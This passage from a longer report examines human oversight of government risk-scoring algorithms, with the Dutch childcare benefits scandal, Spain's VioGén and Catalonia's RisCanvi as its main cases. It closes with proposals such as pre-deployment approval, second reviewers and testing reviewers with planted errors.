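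Poland's profiling tool ended because of its legal basis. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a ministerial regulation was not enough to authorise the collection of the profiling data, and the tool went out of use in 2019, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. Counsellors could have corrected individual profiles, but they had no power to decide whether the state should sort people in this way.

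### Why a low override rate proves little

A low override rate can mean that officials simply obey the software or that the software is excellent, though critics often cite it as proof of obedience. For example, officials might override only 50 of 1,000 results from each of two systems, in one case because they defer to the software and in the other because it is usually right.

| | System A | System B |
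|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 50 | 200 |
| Errors that officials corrected | 50 | 25 |
| Errors that officials missed | 0 | 175 |
| Correct results that officials changed to wrong ones | 0 | 25 |
| Errors after the review | 0 | 200 |

Officials overrode 5 per cent of results in both systems. In system A, they found every error. In system B, they found one in eight, and half of their overrides replaced a correct result with a wrong one. After the review, system B had as many errors as before, although some of the people harmed were different.

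A higher override rate would not show that human review reduces errors either. If the officials in system B overrode 200 results and were right about half of them, they would correct 100 errors and create 100 new ones, leaving the total number of errors at 200. The high override rate in air passenger screening likewise does not show by itself that review reduces errors there.

### The data that would tell the systems apart

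An authority could compare the scores with what happened later, but this is difficult because the scores affect what happens. According to the ministry's book, police protect women more intensively when the form shows a higher risk, so violence that the form correctly predicted may never occur. If an officer raises a woman's risk level from low to high and her former partner stays away, the officer may have prevented an attack or may have been wrong about the danger. An inmate who is refused release cannot reoffend outside, so the prison cannot learn whether the refusal was necessary.

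Outcomes are more informative when officials accepted a low score, because they then did little to change what happened. But later harm does not prove that the score was wrong. If the software correctly gives each of 100 women an 8 per cent risk, about eight will be harmed. Someone has to read those files and check whether any contained a sign, such as a recorded death threat, that should have led the officer to raise the risk level.

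Blind second assessments avoid some of these difficulties. Another trained official assesses the same case without seeing the software's result or the first official's decision. The sample must include cases in which the first official agreed with the software, because any missed errors are in those cases. In the illustration, officials accepted 950 results from each system. If reliable assessors rechecked 190 from each, they would expect to find no errors in system A and about 35 in system B.

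Assessors would make mistakes too, and they cannot tell from a paper file how frightened a woman was at the police station. Their disagreement with a risk score is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof of an error. Spain's 2004 law on gender violence provided for teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors who could have offered an independent view. According to AlgorithmWatch, austerity after the 2008 financial crisis sharply reduced the number of these teams that were created.

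The reasons officials give for overrides can show what the software lacks. If 30 officers raise a risk level because the man has just lost a custody case, the ministry can test whether to add that to the form. VioGén already collects reasons from officers who disagree with the score, but this extra step makes disagreeing slower than agreeing and may discourage a tired officer from raising a score. Eticas recommends adding an officer's written justification to the score. Applying this to every case would reduce the difference, but it would take time, and officers might start pasting in the same sentence.

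### The case for the tools

The agencies have good arguments for using these tools. The Spanish ministry argues in its book that a standard calculation makes the judgments of tens of thousands of assessors less subjective, while still letting the officers who know a case best correct the result. Without it, a woman's protection could depend even more on which officer was on duty. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such instruments, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was "among the best things available".

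A 2017 study by VioGén's developers measured its accuracy as an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with further violence than to one without. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. VioGén is clearly better than chance, but it still ranks about a fifth to a third of such pairs the wrong way round. Eticas objects that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped develop it. Eticas offered the ministry a free internal audit, which never took place.

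*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) provides a more direct comparison between RisCanvi-supported and unaided judgement. Members of the public, students and professionals predicted whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Their predictions were systematically more accurate with support from a machine-learning version of the tool. The study shows that the information can help people, but it doesn't show that prison staff use it well, because the participants were not deciding on anyone's release.

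According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, the Catalan justice department also defends RisCanvi by citing a success rate of 75 to 80 per cent and an outside audit that found a "robust predictive capacity". A success rate means little without the base rate, which here is the share of inmates who commit violent acts. If 80 per cent of inmates never committed a violent act, a tool that rated everyone as safe would also be right 80 per cent of the time and would miss every violent inmate. The department concedes that RisCanvi sometimes misses dangerous people.

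The two parts of the agencies' defence also need separate evidence. If the software predicts better than officials do, a low override rate may be desirable, because more overrides could make the results worse. But then the authority cannot just cite the official as the safeguard against the software's errors. It has to show that the few overrides its staff make are mostly correct, and the 95 per cent figure is not evidence of that.

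VioGén's rule that officers may raise a risk level but not lower it is easier to defend. An unnecessary patrol does less harm than a missed danger, and the rule stops a sceptical officer from dismissing a woman whom the software rates as at risk. However, officers who guard one woman unnecessarily cannot protect another. Later assessments can lower the level. Under the 2025 rules, police must normally carry out the first within 15 days at medium risk or above, then repeat it within 72 hours for extreme risk, 7 days for high risk and 30 days for medium risk.

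## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: humans in the loop, no working oversight

Spanish police and Catalan prison staff fill in the forms used to calculate the scores they review, so they have some idea of what a score is based on. But Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit applications received a high risk score with no explanation. The Dutch tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

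### Pay first, check later

The Dutch childcare benefit, introduced in 2005, covers up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax administration's benefits office pays in advance, works out the final amount afterwards and reclaims any excess. Parents get help quickly, but the sum involved in an error can grow for months before anyone finds it.

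From 2011 the government put more emphasis on fighting fraud. Pressure to do so grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. In 2013 the tax administration set up an anti-fraud team, CAF, to look for people who organised such schemes, including childcare providers. The benefits office began using its risk classification model the same year.

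The tax administration also had to show that its new methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their cost. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive. Wrongly accusing a parent counted as a success until someone overturned the accusation, whereas clearing an honest parent brought in no money.

### How the model selected applications

The model learned from past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare. The model then scored new and amended applications from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled past incorrect ones.

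Each month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications for manual review, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The benefits office also said that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8. Its director said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later, a sensible goal for a benefit paid in advance.

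One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, and the authority found documents confirming its use from March 2016 to October 2018.

Nationality is legitimately relevant to the benefit because foreign applicants generally qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it penalised people for being foreign whether or not they met that condition. The authority concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory.

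### What the reviewers knew

The reviewers could check the details a parent had entered, phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to an office. They then decided whether the parent was entitled to the benefit. But they couldn't see which indicators had produced the score, even though the case file showed them the parent's nationality.

Suppose a mother's application received a high risk score because her daycare centre was 40 kilometres from her home. A reviewer who knew this could have asked about it and learned that the centre was next to her workplace. Without the reason for the score, the reviewer would have had to search the whole file for something wrong.

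Amnesty International describes the model as a "black box", and for the reviewers it was. The office itself knew more about how the model worked, and gave the authority eight scorecards listing the indicators and their points. It could probably have shown reviewers which indicators had contributed most to each score. Reviewers seem to have lacked this information because of how the office organised the work, rather than because of a technical limit.

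Parents knew even less, because the office asked them for more evidence but consistently refused to explain what was missing or wrong. A parent who doesn't know which document is missing can't send it, so the reviewer may never receive the information that would clear up the suspicion.

### The model, the recovery rules and the staff

The model's direct effect was to delay payments. After a high score, the office could withhold the new amount while it asked for documents, and it paid the arrears if the reviewer approved the application. Even a delay could be serious, since a single parent with two children, working full-time on the minimum wage, could receive more than €3,000 a month in benefits, according to Amnesty International.

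Parents lost much more when the office reclaimed benefits. It could reclaim everything it had paid if a childcare contract lacked a signature, or if a parent paid their own contribution late or only in part.

For example, suppose a mother has childcare costs of €12,500 and receives a benefit covering 96 per cent of them, or €12,000. She should pay the remaining €500 herself but pays only €400. If the office based her benefit on the €12,400 the daycare centre received, she would be entitled to €11,904 and would have to repay €96. Under all-or-nothing recovery, she would have to repay the full €12,000.

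A second rule made such debts harder to repay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the office automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out paying in instalments. The office used this threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The mother's €12,000 debt would far exceed the threshold, while her €96 debt would fall well under it. Poorer parents received the largest benefits, so they were the most likely to owe more than €3,000 and the least able to pay it at once.

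Staff also singled people out without the model. CAF sometimes looked up risk scores but did not use them to choose its cases. In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials requested data on all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In another case they did the same for 363 Bulgarians. Amnesty International also reports that officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

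The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure covers the office's supervision as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed.

Nobody has established how many of the victims the model selected. At 100 applications a month, staff would have reviewed about 1,200 a year, in a scheme with some 583,000 households. The real number may have been higher, but the model is unlikely to account for most of the victims. Even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged parents who had made genuine but trivial mistakes, and the office would still have reclaimed their full benefit.

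### Lawyers and managers inside the tax administration

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote in a memo that the benefits office had acted wrongly in a major CAF case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. She had recognised the problem but had no power to stop the recoveries.

The tax administration also bypassed its own data protection officer. It kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, that recorded fraud suspicions and requests for information about more than 244,000 people. The data protection authority fined it €3.7 million over the list, according to the tax news site Nextens. A government letter published by the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer, shows that €450,000 of the fine was for failing to ask the officer's advice during a data protection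 impact assessment.

Managers and ministers could have changed the policy. In the speech *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, Van Dam (2020), who chaired parliament's first inquiry, described several moments when they could have prevented, reduced or repaired the harm. An advisory committee found that the benefits office had deliberately pushed enforcement to its limits and beyond. These findings make it hard to blame the scandal on a few careless reviewers.

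### The ombudsman and the courts

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, reported on 232 affected families and found that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh with them. The ombudsman can recommend a remedy but can't order one.

In February 2018 the ombudsman began a second investigation, into the risk profiles, but ended it that December. The data protection authority obtained the documents that the tax administration had sent the ombudsman for this investigation, and they contradicted what the administration had told the authority about nationality data.

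Parents could also go to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for benefits disputes, accepted all-or-nothing recovery for years. It did not rule until October 2019 that the office could consider the costs a parent had actually paid. Until then, an appeal was of little use to a parent who really had missed part of a payment, because the judge could confirm that the office had applied the rule correctly and leave the rule in place.

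The courts' failure had wider effects than one reviewer's mistake, because lower courts and officials follow the highest court's reading of the law. A careful official who thought a €12,000 demand was absurd could find years of judgments supporting the demand.

### Parliament

Members of parliament had helped create the pressure to fight fraud, and the House had approved the law the office relied on. Some members later helped expose the scandal by persistently questioning ministers. But the House did not appoint its first inquiry until July 2020, about three years after the ombudsman's report on the 232 families.

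The inquiry published its findings that December in the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "Unprecedented injustice". According to Nextens, it found failures in the cabinet, the House itself, two ministries, the courts and the tax administration. A second, broader inquiry into fraud policy reported in February 2024. Its main conclusion was that all three branches of government had been "blind" to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

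These inquiries had much broader powers than a reviewer or a judge in a single case. They could question ministers under oath and compare what different institutions had known. But they examined the policy after it had done most of its damage.

### The data protection authority

The authority received a tip about the use of nationality in April 2017 and a similar one in July. When asked, the tax administration told the authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office conceded in April 2019 that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete. In May 2018 the system had held dual nationalities for 1.4 million people.

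Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's chair, said the tax administration had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The authority inspected the systems itself on the day of the director's admission, two years after the first tip. It might have discovered the truth sooner if it hadn't relied on written answers.

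The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its findings in July 2020 and imposed fines totalling €2.75 million in November 2021 (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The benefits office had already removed the nationality indicator from its model in October 2018. It did so because retraining showed that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors, not because any outside check had forced the removal.

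The authority originally intended to examine compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR, but it based its final conclusions on the GDPR's general requirements that organisations process data lawfully and fairly. Those requirements apply even when a person makes the decision, so having a human reviewer was no defence.

### What human review could have changed

Human review did not reliably protect these parents because reviewers did not know the reason for a score and worked for an institution that rewarded suspicion. Staff who screened air passengers had a clearer task because they could often check a match against a simple fact.

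Showing the Dutch reviewers the indicators would have helped them correct some mistaken suspicions. It wouldn't have helped the mother who really had underpaid by €100, unless the reviewer could also reclaim only a proportionate amount. Only the benefits office, the courts or lawmakers could give all parents that proportionate treatment.

The case is weak evidence that people can't correct algorithms, because the office never gave its reviewers a fair chance to do so. It also doesn't show that the algorithm alone caused the scandal. Amnesty International declines to attribute all the harm to discrimination and describes the model as one part of a wider failure. The model still mattered, because the parents it selected were exposed to everything that followed.

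### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. About 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021, and 19,000 of them had received compensation.

By the end of 2025, the redress agency had assessed all applications, more than 69,000 in total (*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). That total includes people the agency did not recognise as victims, so it isn't a count of affected families. Recognised parents had received an average of €40,400 after this assessment.

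Parents claim compensation for further losses, such as a lost home or job, through a separate process. The government has simplified it into two routes, with standard amounts for most parents and an individual calculation for complicated cases, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026). Another 286 parents applied for this compensation in April and May 2026, after the deadline had passed. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, several thousand times the fine over nationality data.

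Paying standard amounts is faster than proving each loss, but less precise. Amnesty International objected in 2021 that the original flat payment offered no effective redress for discrimination. Money also can't undo some consequences, such as children being taken into care.

### The register and the algorithm coordinator

In December 2022, the Dutch government opened a public register where agencies describe the algorithms they use and what they use them for. Amnesty International had called for such a register because parents, journalists and even oversight bodies had struggled to find out that the risk model existed. An entry on the model might have let them ask about the citizenship indicator years earlier.

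But a register depends on agencies to report their systems, and no law required them to do so when the register opened. Parents also can't use it to find out why their application received a high score. Other early reforms were voluntary too, including a human rights impact assessment that the government recommended to public bodies. The AI Act will require some deployers to carry out a similar assessment.

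In January 2023 the data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms. It gathers information on risks across sectors and helps other regulators work together, but it does not approve each algorithm before an agency uses it. This could address the fragmented supervision that Amnesty International criticised, in which each body saw only part of the problem.

In its annual report for 2023, the authority warned that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). One year was little time for the new role to have an effect, but the scandal had been public for much longer.

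Later evidence is mixed. In July 2025 the authority found that the tax administration had processed data unlawfully in another database, the Risk Analysis Model (RAM), had distinguished between people by nationality without a known justification, and had avoided supervision for years by not reporting the database. The authority was also examining six comparable systems, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025). Much of this concerned past conduct, but it shows how a public register could omit the systems that most need attention.

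The authority has since become more demanding. At its request, the tax administration submitted a plan on 1 December 2025 for testing its automated selection tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) assesses that plan. The plan arrived on time, an improvement on the misleading answers of 2017. But four years after the fine over nationality data, the administration was still planning how to check whether its tools were lawful.

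The authority has also published a tool on meaningful human intervention, in which it tells organisations to give reviewers the information that the benefits office withheld. It was still supervising the tax administration more intensively than usual in March 2026, when it reassessed the administration's internal privacy staff (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026). Such continuing supervision could catch a bad selection rule before it harms thousands of people, provided the authority inspects the systems as well as the plans.

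## Proposals to make the institution responsible for oversight

The Dutch parents needed the all-or-nothing recovery rule changed, and no reviewer could change it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments generally expect too much of reviewers. He would require a public agency to prove, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the staff who check it are able to do so.

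### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasise that officials must keep their discretion. A third group requires "meaningful" human involvement. All three approaches assume that a person can tell when the software is wrong.

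His first claim is that people mostly can't oversee software effectively. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and training and explanations don't reliably help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out the irony that an agency often buys software because it expects better decisions than people make, and then asks people to catch the software's mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied automation in industry, wrote in 1983 that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", a passage the EDPS quotes in its 2025 analysis.

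"Impossible" is too strong as a general rule. Bainbridge's argument applies best to someone checking a computer's calculations in real time, and less to an official who has information the computer lacks, such as why an employee clocked in late. The recruiters at Jobindex corrected some of their software's bias. Sterz and colleagues also describe a design in which the software produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the decision is automated. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this makes the final decisions more accurate.

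Green leaves open how good human oversight could become. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an agency can't assume its reviewers will catch errors and has to test them, which is enough to justify his proposal.

His second claim is that oversight rules help bad systems get adopted. Suppose a city is considering software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse, and a trial shows that it wrongly recommends refusing many disabled people. The council would probably reject the software if it made the decisions itself. But if an official takes the final decision, the seller can argue that the software only advises, and the council may approve it. If the official then misses most of the mistakes, the oversight rule has made claimants worse off.

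This is hard to prove, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule. But some companies have relied on reviewers in this way. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.

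### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that oversight rules let agencies and software companies shift the blame for harm to front-line staff. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

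One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. The operators had shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline.

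Technical standards can have the same effect. Under the American certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then handles the takeover badly, only the pilot is considered to have failed. An oversight law would work the same way if a provider could comply by supplying an override button and a warning.

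The person in the crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's own automatic braking. But the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS. Elish argues that the blame fell on the driver before anyone had examined the decisions that Uber's engineers made.

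Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, but only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame just after an accident, when little else is known.

Elish examined a few famous accidents and how Americans saw them, but did not study legal liability. The cases don't show how common the problem is. Newspapers rarely report a single refused benefit claim, so blame in a benefits office is more likely to come from a manager than from the press.

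Overseers may feel less responsible than others think they are. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash. An overseer whom an employer appoints in name only may therefore take the blame without feeling in charge.

### Approval before use

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. If no such evidence exists, the agency would have to run experiments with people and the algorithm together. Second, the public would be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

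The city could test its benefits software on several hundred old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Some officials would decide them with the software and others without it. If the officials using the software wrongly refused more disabled people than the others did, the city would have to improve the software, change how officials use it, or drop it. If the test went well, the council would publish the results, hear from claimants and vote.

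In the Netherlands, a justification published in 2013 might have revealed the citizenship indicator before the model scored any parents. But members of parliament were pressing for a tougher approach to fraud at the time and might have approved the model anyway. Benefit claimants are a minority, and many have little time to attend a hearing. Green acknowledges that public participation remains a challenge.

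The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, but adds that lawmakers should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights. This matters because a vote shouldn't make discrimination acceptable. Green's proposal also covers only government. A bank could test its loan officers in the same way, but it has no voters to approve the results, so a regulator would have to approve them.

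### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Approval doesn't keep overseers competent or honest once a system is running. Laux, who co-wrote the study of automation bias discussed earlier, addresses this problem with "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by planning for officials to fail or abuse their power. Elections and independent courts exist partly for this reason. Laux applies this reasoning to the people who oversee AI, and the EDPS sets out his six principles.

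| Principle | What it could mean for the city |
|---|---|
| Justification | The benefits office reports why it needs the software and what it expects to achieve |
| Periodic mandates | A different auditor takes over every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide disputed cases |
| Limited institutional competence | The body that audits the software doesn't also buy it |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can challenge failures of oversight in court |
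| Transparency | The office publishes how oversight works and how well reviewers did in tests |

Some of these principles conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years is less likely to become too friendly with the office, but their knowledge of its software leaves with them. A panel may correct one member's prejudice or share it. Two reviewers may disagree, so the office needs a rule for handling disagreements.

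Transparency makes the other principles more useful. A claimant who sues over poor oversight will struggle if nobody has measured how many mistakes the reviewers miss. However, the EDPS warns that institutionalised distrust may not work if an organisation's own norms are biased, and the recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's study tended to put their employer's interests first. Laux presents the principles as a framework for local arrangements and doesn't claim that they would make AI risk-free.

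### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the individual, but their conditions also show what the institution has to provide. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective only with all four of the following:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that colleagues always ignore.
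- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is too dull to hold anyone's attention, may not be able to.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

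Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, which helps to identify a moral crumple zone. The Dutch reviewers who couldn't see the reasons for a risk score lacked epistemic access, so it would be unfair to hold them fully responsible for missing what those reasons would have revealed. Responsibility can also be shared, and the office that withheld the reasons had the knowledge and power to provide them.

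An overseer's intentions depend partly on the employer. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent them debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. According to the EDPS, management set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

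The job itself can also create a conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to find the best applicants and make sure that the software treats everyone fairly. These tasks conflict if fairness requires inviting applicants who look weaker on paper. Assigning the tasks to different people would help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a stimulating job with some autonomy could also improve an overseer's intentions, though it can't stop someone determined to do harm.

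Sterz and colleagues note that making overseers account for their decisions may encourage them to pay attention. But if overseers have to give reasons only when they override the system, as with VioGén, this may discourage them from disagreeing with it. The employer could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, whether or not the overseer agreed with the system.

The AI Act covers the first three conditions fairly well, but contains little about intentions. Article 14 also calls for overseers to interpret a system's output without mentioning its input. A benefits official who understands a refusal score perfectly will still be misled if the software has read a monthly income as a weekly one.

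The four conditions help identify what an overseer lacks, but they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately left this open because it depends on the context. An agency still has to measure how many mistakes its overseers catch.

### Giving overseers time and authority

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its earlier analysis into practical measures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance. Many of its measures would also suit a city or a bank.

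Several proposals in the EDPS checklist address lack of time. Operators, as the EDPS calls overseers, should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while they oversee the system, and a break after high-stakes or distressing decisions. The checklist doesn't specify the maximum. If the city allowed 40 claims in a seven-hour shift, an official would have about ten minutes for each. Managers would have to make sure that this maximum didn't become a target.

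Other proposals address the fear of disagreeing with the software. In some Polish job centres, local managers discouraged or prohibited counsellors from changing an unemployed person's profile because they feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS recommends that the job description explicitly mention the power to override. Operators should also be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic problem.

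The power to stop the system matters because overriding a decision corrects only one case. If an official finds three refusals in one morning that were all based on misread monthly income, stopping the system could protect claimants whose files the official will never open. But a checklist, unlike a law such as the Platform Work Directive, can't protect an official from dismissal.

### Adding a second reviewer

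The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects. As with the two-person check of a biometric match, this helps only if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes. Suppose the city's software recommends 2,000 refusals in a year, and 500 of them are wrong.

| Review | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| One reviewer, who catches 60% | 200 |
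| An independent second reviewer, who catches 60% of the rest | 80 |
| A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first | 200 |

A real second reviewer might catch 30 per cent of what the first had missed, which would leave 140 wrong refusals.

The EDPS describes two ways to organise the reviews. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, neither knows what the other decided. Parallel review makes the two people more independent, but both may still follow the same misleading score. A second assessment made without seeing the software's result would avoid this.

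The checklist also calls for a procedure to settle disagreements and for records of how often reviewers disagree. A high rate of agreement, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that the decisions are right.

Improving the software could help almost as much as adding a reviewer. If the city halved the number of wrong refusals to 250 and a single reviewer still caught 60 per cent of them, 100 would remain. But reviewers may pay less attention as the software improves, so the city would have to measure their performance again.

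### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An override rate doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers missed. One solution is to plant some mistakes. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons and other threats to X-ray images of bags. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted the threat. They have a reason to stay alert because they don't know when the next one will appear.

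The EDPS recommends similar tests for other automated systems, as long as they don't harm individuals or the operators' performance. The city could add 100 invented claims, each with a wrong refusal, to its officials' normal work. Suppose they catch 60. Their estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. With 400 planted errors, the margin would be about 5 points.

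The city can then estimate how many real mistakes its officials missed. If they correctly overturned 300 real refusals and their detection rate is 60 per cent, there were about 300 / 0.6 = 500 wrong refusals, and they missed about 200. At a detection rate of 70 per cent they would have missed about 130, and at 50 per cent about 300. This range is rough, but it is more useful than knowing only that officials overrode 15 per cent of refusals.

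If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will overstate how well the officials catch errors. The city can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. It also has to remove the invented claims before anyone acts on them.

Auditors can find such unexpected errors by sampling logs. The checklist gives 10 per cent as an example sampling rate and recommends including different kinds of outcome. After one reviewer has overturned 300 wrong refusals, 1,700 refusals remain, of which 200 are wrong. A random 10 per cent sample would contain 170 refusals, about 20 of them wrong. An auditor who found most of the 20 might notice a pattern, such as misread incomes.

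The other 180 claimants would still receive no benefit unless the city reopened similar cases. The EDPS warned in its earlier analysis that sampling happens after the decision and can miss errors that affect small groups. If only 30 of the refusals concerned foster parents, the sample would contain about three. The auditor could deliberately include more refusals of foster parents, and more cases in which the software's confidence was low.

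### Making sure the institution learns

After a failure, the checklist calls for a root-cause analysis, a step-by-step search for the underlying problem. If an official confirmed a wrong refusal, the investigator would ask why the software got it wrong, how many files the official had that day, and whether the screen showed the claimant's income. This is the practical answer to Elish's crumple zone, because it looks for causes beyond the official. The organisation should then use the findings to improve the system and its training.

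The EDPS also wants managers to receive some training in oversight and regular figures on it, such as error detection and override rates. Managers need this because an official can report a shortage of time but usually can't hire more staff. The organisation should also reconsider its oversight when the software changes, since officials may have learned to look for mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

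An institution can still fail to act on reports, as the Dutch tax administration did with Sandra Palmen's memo. The checklist also recommends independent audits, which give someone outside management a chance to see the same evidence.

### Systems that need too much correction

The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm shouldn't go into production until the organisation has properly reduced the risks. This supports Green's second claim, because an agency couldn't then use a reviewer to justify software it knew to be poor.

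The rule is sensible but leaves "frequent" undefined. Whether corrections are frequent can depend on whether one counts matches or passengers. Reviewers of air passenger matches discarded more than 80 per cent of them, but the software flagged only 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, so reviewers had to correct it for about one passenger in 200. The harm done before the correction also matters. A passenger whose match is discarded before landing suffers much less than a claimant who waits two months for a reviewer to restore a benefit.

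The rule could also encourage managers to hide problems. If a high override rate could take the software out of use, a manager who wanted to keep it might discourage overrides, making the software appear to need little correction. The agency should therefore judge the software by how often people need to intervene, which it can estimate from independent checks of sampled cases.

### Cost, delay and other objections

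These checks take a lot of staff time. In the illustration, an independent second reviewer would read the 1,700 remaining refusals to find 120 mistakes. At ten minutes per refusal, that is about 283 hours, or 2.4 hours per mistake. This seems well worth it when a family's main income is at stake, but probably not for a €20 parking fine. The EDPS accepts lighter measures for lower-risk systems. Proper checks are part of the cost of a high-risk system, and a city that can't afford them has underestimated that cost.

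Green's approval process would also take time, and claimants may be worse off in the meantime. If officials wrongly refuse 800 people a year without the software and would wrongly refuse only 200 with it, each month of delay means 50 more wrong refusals. This is a serious objection when the existing process is bad. Testing the software on old claims would shorten the delay, and the council could first approve a small trial. But the city can't know that the software would prevent those 50 refusals until it has tested it.

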